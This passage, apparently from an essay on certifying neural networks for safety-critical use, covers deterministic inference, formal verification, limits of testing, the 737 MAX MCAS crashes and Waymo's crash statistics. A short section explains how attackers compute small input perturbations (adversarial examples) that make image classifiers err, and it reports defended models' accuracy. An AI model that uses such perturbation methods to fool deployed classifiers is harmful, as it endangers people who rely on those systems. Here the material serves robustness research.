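The slowdown can be worse on a busy server. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a deterministic answer, but the whole batch had to use the slower routines, and the server's output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues found losses of up to 74% and developed a faster method. It processes each prompt separately, then pads the batches with dummy entries while the model writes its answers, to keep the batch size constant. This produced between 15% and 324% more text per second than the fixed-order routines. It also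 makes seeded random draws repeatable, but only on the same hardware and software.

Some products advertised as deterministic aren't fully deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic modes of two widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. With one model, three of the four configurations passed every test. With another, Gemma 3, all four failed in every category, including splitting a long prompt into pieces and reusing stored work from an earlier request. Qin and colleagues built their own system and used software to check a proof that such choices can't alter the scores, under stated assumptions about the hardware and compiler. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

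A regulator could therefore require a language model to be deterministic, and its maker could comply, though with some drawbacks. Nondeterminism does not justify excluding neural networks altogether.

### Random training and a repeatable result

Training also involves chance, from the random starting weights and usually from the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data normally produce different networks.

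Developers can make training repeatable too. In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), two independent training runs produced identical curves. With repeatable training, engineers who suspect that bad examples caused a fault can remove them, train again and know that any difference comes from the examples rather than from chance. It also lets an auditor confirm that a delivered network came from the data its maker declared.

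But as with an evolutionary search, an exact rerun reproduces every flaw, so repeatable training doesn't make the network any safer. The safety of people near the machine depends on the particular set of weights it runs, so a requirement for repeatable behaviour should apply to that set. If the maker trains another network, even by the same method, the evidence for the old one doesn't automatically apply to it.

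### Why a fixed network can still surprise people

Engineers rely on similar inputs giving similar results, as when a bridge that holds ten tonnes also holds nine, but neural networks often violate this assumption. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause an error. Training works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error. An attacker can use much the same calculation, keeping the weights fixed, to find which small change to each pixel of an image would increase it.

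Researchers have worked on defences for more than a decade, mostly by adding such examples to the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of pictures correctly, but only 75.28% when an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack therefore makes it misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right. The defence also reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary model gets 99.5% of them right, so the robust one makes about 13 times as many mistakes.

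Results are similar for larger photographs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four defended networks trained on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The best network's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 62.3% under attacks of up to 4 steps.

An attacker isn't the main worry for most saws, and random dirt on a lens is unlikely to form exactly the wrong pattern. But Reznik and colleagues also found more general failures. They used an evolutionary search to steer an image generator towards pictures on which two of the defended networks disagreed, where one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". They showed 1,008 of these pictures to 60 people. The other participants' majority choice predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time, while each network matched people's choices only about half the time.

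The second figure is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and so their scores had to average 50%. A fairer comparison uses 17 other defended networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. All these networks are fixed formulas, but nobody could predict from a good score on ordinary photographs how they would label these pictures.

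### A deterministic system that killed people

MCAS, part of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner's flight-control software, contained no machine learning. It was meant to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport-safety investigator, describes the rule MCAS followed. If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle exceeded a speed-dependent threshold, MCAS tilted the tail to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with a switch, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS tilted the tail again.

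MCAS took the angle from only one sensor at a time. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty calibration made that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS responded as designed, repeatedly pushing the nose down until the aircraft dived into the Java Sea. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia less than five months later, and the two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

KNKT lists several contributing factors besides the sensor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react correctly and in time, but the manuals didn't mention MCAS. The alert for disagreement between the aircraft's two angle sensors wasn't working. The night before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same bad sensor, cut the power to the tail's motor and landed safely. The software followed the same rule on both flights, so someone who knew the rule and the sensor reading could have predicted what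 it would do, but the pilots didn't know either one.

Sources disagree on whether the design broke any rule. KNKT says that reliance on a single sensor met all certification requirements, while a fact sheet from House Transportation Committee Democrats (2020) says it contradicted an FAA requirement. The committee's majority staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), notes that both Boeing and the FAA had suggested the certification was compliant, and takes this as clear evidence that the regulatory system was flawed. In any case, requiring determinism would not have stopped MCAS.

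### Is determinism worth requiring anyway?

Determinism is useful even if it isn't sufficient for safety, because it makes tests much more informative. Suppose a component fails a test in one run out of 100, and an engineer tries to repair it. If the repair does nothing, the next run will still pass 99% of the time. But if a deterministic component fails a test and then passes the same test after a repair, the repair must have changed something. Determinism is also why one pass through all 256 switch combinations was enough to verify the small network in the first section.

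Determinism also helps after accidents. Because MCAS followed a fixed rule, investigators could explain its actions from the flight recorder's data, and they had crews refly the accident in a simulator. Qin and colleagues point out that the operator of an ordinary language-model server may be unable to reproduce the response to a single request, because it depended on the traffic at the time. A good log of inputs and outputs would still show what the system did, but investigators need repeatability to find out what it would have done if one input had been different.

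Engineers also use determinism to detect broken hardware. They run the same calculation on two or three computers and compare the results. If healthy computers always agree exactly, any difference indicates a fault. But comparison can also work without exact repeatability. Two healthy sensors never agree perfectly, so engineers allow a margin, and a disagreement of 21 degrees would have exceeded any sensible margin. Comparing identical copies of a program also can't reveal a mistake in the program itself, because the copies will agree on the same wrong answer.

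The opposing view is that randomness is harmless if its effects have a known limit, and that it sometimes helps. When two controllers that share a radio channel transmit at the same moment, neither message gets through. They will collide forever if both wait a fixed tenth of a second before trying again. Random waiting times are safer, and an engineer can calculate by how much. If each controller picks one of eight waiting times at random, the chance of another collision is 1 in 8, and the chance of five more in a row is 1 in 8⁵, or about 1 in 33,000.

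That calculation works because the designer knows the odds and each draw is independent. With a language model, the software computes the probability of each token, but nobody knows in advance how likely a given prompt is to produce a dangerous answer, so people have to estimate that from many runs. Making the model fully deterministic doesn't remove the danger. A prompt that sometimes produced a bad answer would then always produce a good answer or always produce a bad one, and the makers may not have tried that prompt. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic language models altogether.

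For most purposes, a rule could require reproducibility instead of banning randomness. A maker would record the seed, the inputs and the exact hardware and software versions, and use routines whose results don't depend on the batch. Engineers could then replay any run, and the system could still vary its behaviour between runs. The radio controllers could comply with such a rule, but they would need different seeds. With the same seed, they would choose the same waiting times and their transmissions would keep colliding.

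## Can the behaviour of a trained network be proved?

If a network behaves repeatably, testing shows an engineer what it will do on the inputs tried, but knowing what it will do on the rest takes a proof. Some critics of neural networks object that such proofs are impossible in principle, and they can cite Rice's theorem. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, such as ever producing the number 7. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none does.

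An algorithm that runs a program to see whether it produces a 7 may never finish, because some programs run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop.

A frozen network isn't an arbitrary program, though. It does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input and then stops, and a digital computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so in principle somebody could try them all, as with the machine with eight guard switches. Rice's theorem also rules out only a single method that works for every program, not a proof about a particular one. Otherwise, it would rule out proofs about hand-written software too.

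The theorem is more relevant to an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs, because predicting everything the agent might do includes predicting what those programs do. Real computers have limited memory, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't apply to them either, but there are far too many cases to check them all.

The main obstacle to proving how a frozen network behaves is the amount of computation required. Even the crude black-and-white camera in the first section can produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ different pictures, which is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to cover huge numbers of inputs at once.

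### A small proof

Most work on proofs about networks deals with ReLU units. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the rule that replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. Take a tiny network with two such units and one input x, which can be any number from −1 to 1:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

An engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The cheapest method is to bound each unit separately. ReLU(x) is at most 1 and so is ReLU(−x), which gives

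y ≤ 1 + 1 = 2

This is true, but it doesn't prove the property or show that the network is unsafe. The bound is loose because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

The engineer can get a better bound by splitting the problem according to the sign of x:

- If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0, so y = x ≤ 1.
- If x < 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x, so y = −x ≤ 1.

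In both cases y ≤ 1, which proves the property for every x in the range. Each case is easy to check because the network is a linear formula once the engineer knows which units are active (passing their input on) and which are inactive (giving zero).

The number of possible cases makes proof difficult. Each unit can be active or inactive, so a network with n units has up to 2ⁿ combinations. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

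Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) state in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Solutions to problems in NP are quick to check. Here the solution is an unsafe input, which anyone can check by running the network on it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves all of them quickly.

Building a logic puzzle into a network shows why. Suppose the puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy m conditions of the form "a or b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network can add up these expressions and subtract a − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable, which penalises values between 0 and 1. Its output reaches m only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving that the output always stays below m therefore means proving that the puzzle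 has no solution, and deciding whether puzzles of this kind have a solution is a standard NP-complete problem.

However, NP-completeness describes the worst case. A network that somebody trained to steer a drone is unlikely to contain a fiendish logic puzzle.

### How verifiers avoid most of the cases

A verifier, meaning a program that searches for these proofs, can often do without splitting by using better bounds. In the small network, ReLU(x) never rises above the straight line (x + 1)/2 when x is between −1 and 1, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives

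y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1

The x cancels out, which proves the property without any splitting. This works because the lines include information about how each unit depends on the input, which the separate bounds of 1 leave out.

In larger networks the lines fit less tightly, and the errors build up from layer to layer. Verifiers then combine the bounds with splitting, a method called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole range of inputs. If the bound is too loose, the verifier splits one unit into its active and inactive cases and computes a bound for each. It drops any case whose bound proves the property and splits the others again. It never has to split a unit whose input stays positive, or stays negative, over the whole range. If the bounds show that this is true of 280 of a network's 300 units, at most 2²⁰ combinations remain, or about a million.

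The size of the input range matters so much because it affects how many units can switch. Over a narrow range most units never switch, so the network is close to a single linear formula, whereas most of them may switch over a wide range.

### Proofs about a collision-avoidance system

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid other aircraft. Its designers calculated the best advice for a vast number of possible encounters and stored it in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that the raw calculations take up hundreds of gigabytes and that even a heavily reduced ACAS Xu table exceeds 2 GB, while aircraft computers have hundreds of megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table in much less space.

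Katz and colleagues examined a prototype with 45 of these networks, each with 300 ReLU units. The inputs describe the speed and course of the aircraft and of an intruder, and the output is either "clear of conflict" or advice to turn. Earlier verifiers had handled only very small networks, for example a single layer of 10 to 20 units.

Their program, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the property. It represents each unit by two numbers, its values before and after the ReLU rule, and temporarily allows them to violate that rule. It then repairs one violation at a time with an extended version of the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It can also split the problem into cases and search each one. If every condition holds, the program has found an unsafe input. If every case ends in a violation that no repair can remove, no unsafe input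 exists. Katz and colleagues found that the search could ignore many of the units and needed to split only occasionally.

Researchers used Reluplex to prove, for example, that a network always reports "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away, and never reports it if the intruder is close and on a collision course. They also proved that small changes to certain inputs would not change the advice. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* reports that researchers used Reluplex on ten properties of the networks' advice in all, and that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network.

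These proofs cover selected properties and don't establish that a network agrees with the original table everywhere, which is what safety nets are for. They also don't prove that two aircraft will miss each other, since that depends on how the aircraft move and whether they follow the advice. Researchers have since used a model of the aircraft's motion to prove that simplified open-source versions of the system avoid collisions.

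Verification has become much faster since 2017, and the ACAS Xu networks are now a routine test. But harder questions about the same networks still take a lot of computing time. An engineer may want to know whether any inputs in some range break a property, and also what proportion do. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) reports that an exact count took hours on networks of this size and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones.

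### The largest networks in the verification competition

Since 2020 researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for proving the property or for finding an input that breaks it, and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 tasks, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. They observe that the best verifiers are converging on one approach, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics chips.

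α,β-CROWN won again in 2026, against 12 other tools, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The runner-up, vibecheck, is a verifier that a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It mostly combines known techniques, so it faces the same growth in the number of cases as its rivals.

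The 2026 competition had 3,618 tasks on 553 networks, which varied enormously in size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 6 |
| Classifying sentences | about 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers, small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image classifiers, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 |
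| VGG-16, large photographs | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The time limits give some idea of how fast verification currently is. The 186 ACAS Xu tasks had a total limit of six hours, or just under two minutes each. The 18 tasks for VGG-16, an image classifier and the largest network in the competition, had 20 minutes each.

These are the sizes of the networks that competitors attempted to verify, and they do not show that engineers can now prove any property they like of a network with 138 million parameters. Some of the VGG-16 tasks concern changes to a single pixel, which have little effect on most of the network's units. The lattice networks have only two inputs. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but the α,β-CROWN team proposed them as a challenge because transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU.

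Levy and Perl's claim that exact verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand units is too pessimistic for narrow properties. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN had the top score on all 16 regular benchmarks when the organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences, and those benchmarks included image classifiers with millions of parameters. Levy and Perl's limit is more realistic for properties that cover a wide range of inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance, which found that none was both scalable and complete (certain to reach an answer given enough time).

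Large language models are also transformers, but they are far larger than any of these networks. Qwen3-235B, the model from the Feynman test in the previous section, has about 235 billion parameters, roughly 1,700 times as many as VGG-16 and three million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition.

### Can anyone trust the verifier?

A verifier is a complicated program and can be wrong. In the 2025 competition, three of the seven tools gave answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. Most of these answers came from SobolBox, which samples inputs and looks for the worst ones. Its positive results are, in its author's words, "high-confidence but unsound", so they aren't proofs.

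Rounding is a subtler problem. Most verification methods reason about exact numbers, but the real network rounds after each step, and the result can depend on the hardware, as the previous section explained. Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that broke a property on one computer but not on another. For 2026 the organisers chose a fixed software environment for checking every counterexample. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the verdict reproducible but can't settle borderline cases for all machines. An engineer can reduce the problem by proving a stricter property than required, such as y ≤ 1.4 when the limit is 1.5. The verifier PyRAT also has a mode that accounts for rounding.

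A longer-term goal of the competition is to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A regulator would then only have to trust the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

### What is there to prove about a picture?

Even a faster verifier can only check a property that someone has written down precisely. An engineer can write "Do not turn towards the intruder" as a range of input numbers and a forbidden output, because the network's inputs are the positions, courses and speeds that the rule is about. No one can specify "Recognise a pedestrian" this way, because the inputs are pixels and no one can list the combinations that show a pedestrian.

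Most proofs about perception therefore concern local robustness instead. The engineer starts with a particular picture x₀ that the network labels correctly, and tries to prove that the label stays the same for every slightly altered version:

f(x) = f(x₀) whenever |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here f(x) is the label the network gives to picture x, xᵢ is one of the picture's colour values and ε is the largest permitted change. For the competition's vision transformers, ε is one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Each of the 3,072 colour values can then go up by one, go down by one or stay the same, so there are up to 3³⁰⁷² possible pictures, a number with 1,466 digits. A successful proof covers all of these pictures, which are too many to test one by one.

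The pictures covered by a robustness proof all look identical to a person. The proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian one step to the left, or in the rain, or a different pedestrian. If the network labelled the original picture wrongly, the proof shows only that it gives the near-identical pictures the same wrong label. An engineer could prove robustness for 10,000 photographs and still have no proof about the next one the camera takes.

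Researchers have tried to make these properties more meaningful. In the MetaRoom benchmark, the image changes as it would if the camera moved. But the proofs cover tiny movements, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees, and a robot's camera shakes far more than that.

Another approach is to replace the camera with a network that generates pictures. In one benchmark, the generator receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws the scene. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate is close to the true distance. This property is useful and can be written down. However, a proof would cover only pictures the generator can draw, and nobody can prove that those include everything a real camera might see.

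Specifications are better where they can be based on physics or common sense. One benchmark in the competition checks whether a network that plans the operation of a power grid keeps generators, voltages and transmission lines within their limits. Another, from Collins Aerospace, tests networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. It requires, among other things, that the estimate fall within a given range for certain readings.

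A few benchmarks require a property to hold for every state a machine can be in. The networks in one, Cersyve, have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs. So the most complete proofs are about small controllers, and the proofs about large image networks cover very little of what people want from them. Plans to prove that very capable AI is safe face the same problem of defining "safe".

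### Networks designed to be easier to verify

Engineers can choose architectures that make proofs easier, for example by limiting how sensitive a network is to changes in its input. If no layer can magnify a difference between two inputs, the whole network can't either. Suppose such a network gives a picture a score of 5 for "hand" and 2 for "no hand", and neither score can change by more than the size of the change to the picture. A change smaller than 1.5 can't reverse the order, because each score moves by less than half of the gap of 3. Proving this requires only running the network once and subtracting the scores. However, the limit applies to every input, so the network also can't react sharply when two almost identical pictures need different answers.

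A monotonic network's output never falls when an input rises. If such a network estimates a vehicle's stopping distance from its speed and load, its highest estimate over any range must occur at the highest speed and the heaviest load, so one calculation replaces the entire search. Designers can guarantee this in a ReLU network by forbidding negative weights between the units. However, a monotonic network can't represent anything that rises and then falls, and forbidding negative weights also excludes many curves that only rise.

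Making a network smaller makes it easier to verify, because each unit that the verifier no longer has to split halves the worst-case number of combinations. Removing ten such units divides that number by 1,024. Removing connections helps keep the bounds tight, because fewer errors add up at each unit.

Engineers can also train a network and then replace it with a decision tree or a short program. They record the network's outputs in many situations and fit the tree or program to them, a process called distillation. A tree with 1,000 endpoints divides all possible inputs into 1,000 regions, and a verifier can check them one by one. Because the tree runs in place of the network, the proof applies to the system in use. But the usual kind of tree tests one quantity at a time, so it has to approximate the sloping boundary of even a simple rule, such as "brake if the distance is less than twice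 the speed", in steps. A close approximation needs many tests. Trees that test individual pixels are also poor at recognising objects.

The vision transformers in the competition show how much performance can be lost. To make them manageable, the α,β-CROWN team used only two or three layers and three attention heads, which relate different parts of a picture. The team also replaced a step called layer normalization, which rescales the numbers differently for every picture, with one that uses fixed values after training. The two networks classify about 60% and 62% of the small photographs in CIFAR-10 correctly, far below even the best attack-resistant model in Bunzel's comparison.

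Requiring verifiability reduces accuracy less than this comparison suggests, because the two transformers are tiny and were also trained to resist attacks. Still, a camera system that mislabels four pictures in ten is unfit for a car, even if its errors are easier to study. Simple architectures are better suited to collision avoidance, because it has few inputs and a small network can handle most of the task.

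### AI-written proofs about ordinary code

Proving properties of conventional software now takes far less effort than it did. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that verification used to take years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most projects. Anthropic and Theorem, a company that builds AI for verifying programs, had Anthropic's model Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

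Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned 239 existing fuzz tests into proofs that the program would finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input under 64 MB, which is more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also found and fixed bugs. Reports of the proofs' total length range from 180 million lines, in Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026), to a billion, in Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026).

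The proofs are too long for a person to read, so a small program called the Rocq kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and the AI can try again. This is close to the arrangement Yudkowsky admired in chip design, with an AI in place of the inventive human.

Savings elsewhere have been similarly large. Theorem estimates that it took about two days of human work, instead of 2.75 years, to translate a textbook's 1,276 statements from one proof language to another and prove the translation faithful. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about an entire program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than the RISC-V processors in the Anthropic project but much more widely used.

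One reason AI can do this for a library and not for an image classifier is that programmers build software from parts with separate purposes. A proof can establish that one function never reads past the end of a list and then reuse that fact wherever the program calls the function. A network has no such parts, and a typical weight affects almost every output. The other reason is that "does not crash" means much the same for all software, so nobody has to define what the program is for.

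Proving anything beyond the absence of crashes runs into the specification problem again. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and which assumptions to make. For example, kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* describes a compression program with a proof, in the language Lean, that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than 1 GB returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this specification, so the proof doesn't show that the program makes files smaller.

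*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports that an AI agent then attacked the program with 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the program's own code. It found two bugs, both in areas that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. The Anthropic proofs have similar limits, since they assume a model of the processor and of Linux, and apply only to the parts of each library that the 239 tests use.

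Even so, easier proofs change the argument about architectures. Makers of learned systems have long been able to answer demands for proof by saying that hardly anyone proves ordinary software correct either. That answer is becoming less persuasive, because a regulator who demands proof now asks much less of a company that writes conventional code. If a job has a complete specification, the company may be able to have an AI write both the code and the proof, and it would need some other reason to choose a network, such as the shortage of memory that led to the ACAS Xu networks. Recognising pedestrians has no complete specification, so the company does not have that option.

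## How much can testing show when proof is out of reach?

A carmaker with no complete specification for recognising pedestrians can still test its detector by showing it thousands of pictures, or driving thousands of miles, and counting the mistakes. The best possible result is no mistakes, and a short calculation shows how much evidence of reliability that would provide.

### What a clean record is worth

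Suppose a component fails in a fraction p of the cases it meets, and each test is an independent random draw from those cases. The component passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An assessor wants to run enough tests that a component this bad would probably fail at least one. If she accepts a risk α that it passes them all by luck, she needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

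When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1/α) / p, approximately.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so the assessor needs about 3/p tests without a failure. She needs about 4.6/p for 99% confidence and 6.9/p for 99.9%. "95% confidence" means that a component with a failure probability of p or more has at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a component that passes has a 95% chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how likely the component was to be good before testing.

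IEC 61508 uses this rule. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety of Electrical/Electronic/Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Systems* (2009), which reproduces part 7 of the standard, requires 300 runs to claim a failure probability below 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, and 690,000 runs to claim 1 in 100,000 at 99.9%. The formula gives 300 and 691,000.

The same rule works for failures per hour, with hours of running in place of tests. An annex to the standard lists what each safety integrity level would need at 95% confidence. The last two columns convert its hours into calendar time:

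| Level | Failure-free demands | Failure-free hours | One machine | 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 300 | 3 million | 342 years | 12 days |
| SIL 2 | 3,000 | 30 million | 3,420 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 30,000 | 300 million | 34,200 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 300,000 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

These figures are for the strict end of each level, which for SIL 4 is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) gives 300 million hours for SIL 4, which matches the lenient end. The paper adds that even that many hours are hard to accumulate in practice.

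Testing might support a SIL 4 claim for an emergency stop that rarely has to act, because a test rig that makes one demand a minute could finish 300,000 demands in seven months. Testing can't support the same claim for a controller that acts all the time, unless there are a great many copies to test.

An assessor can continue testing after a failure. With one failure she needs 4.7/p tests in total instead of 3/p, and with two she needs 6.3/p. But if the maker fixes the fault, the count should start again, because the fix may have introduced another fault.

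### A limit for all complex software

Two papers from 1993 worked out what this means for software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight-control system whose probability of failure in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹. At that rate, testing one copy would take 1.1 million years on average to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years. They noted that budgets rarely allow for more than ten copies.

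One possible shortcut is for engineers to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if failures were independent. Engineers therefore have to measure how often versions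 fail together, which takes as much testing as they were trying to avoid.

Running tests faster than real time helps much more with a model that makes occasional decisions than with one that steers. If a program takes a tenth of a second to make each decision and makes one a month, Butler and Finelli's target requires 16 days of testing. At one decision an hour, it requires 32 years. At ten a second, it requires 1.1 million years, the same as testing in real time.

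Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found that when a program has run for some time without failing, a person with no earlier opinion of its reliability should give it a 50% chance of running that long again before its first failure, such as another 1,000 hours after the first 1,000. Anyone who wants to be confident of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have had good reason to expect a million hours before the test began.

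A good record with earlier products doesn't supply such a reason. If all n previous products made by some method met their target, and nothing else is known, the next one has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of meeting its target. After ten successes, the next product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing it. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected replacing software with circuits, because an equally complex circuit can have just as many design faults.

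The limits of testing aren't specific to machine learning. A rule that excluded neural networks only because nobody can test them to 10⁻⁹ would also exclude most of the software in an airliner. Regulators approve that software mainly because of how carefully it was developed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) criticized this approach in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complaining that users of IEC 61508 still hadn't agreed on what reliability its recommended practices achieve.

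Braband and Schäbe, who work for Siemens Mobility and the testing company TÜV Rheinland, explain that the standards treat ordinary software as deterministic and assume that good practice reduces its errors to an acceptable level. They think a learned model's error rate should instead count against the permitted rate of random failures. Developers of neural networks would then have to show an error rate, which is never required for hand-written code.

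There is a reasonable case for treating neural networks more strictly than ordinary code. Testing has the same limits for both, but more evidence of other kinds is available for ordinary code. Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial airliner crash to a failure of software certified under DO-178. (That presumably excludes MCAS because it did what its designers had specified.) Engineers can also read hand-written code and increasingly prove things about it. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proof might one day give almost complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any. The AI-written proofs in the previous section suggest that it soon will.

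A regulator can also set a lower reliability requirement for the component. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, accepts that testing can't show the reliability required for avionics, but questions whether the software has to be that reliable. For example, if a monitor catches most dangerous outputs, the tests only have to support a much weaker claim about the software.

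### What Waymo's record can settle

Driving is a more promising case for testing, because the standard to beat is a human driver. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate for American drivers was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

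Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now almost reached that distance. Its cars, which rely heavily on neural networks, have driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's statement that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Together, the 82% and the 841 imply that Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026.

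The most detailed figures for serious crashes cover the 220 million miles that Waymo's cars drove up to March 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It found 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Waymo puts the difference at 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had 50.

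| Outcome | Miles | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 271 million | about 1,026 | about 185 | 82% | 79–84% |
| Serious injury or death | 220 million | about 50 | about 3 | 94% | 82–99% |

The ranges are 95% intervals that treat the human figure as exact. Chance alone can't explain either result, but the size of the reduction in serious crashes is rather uncertain.

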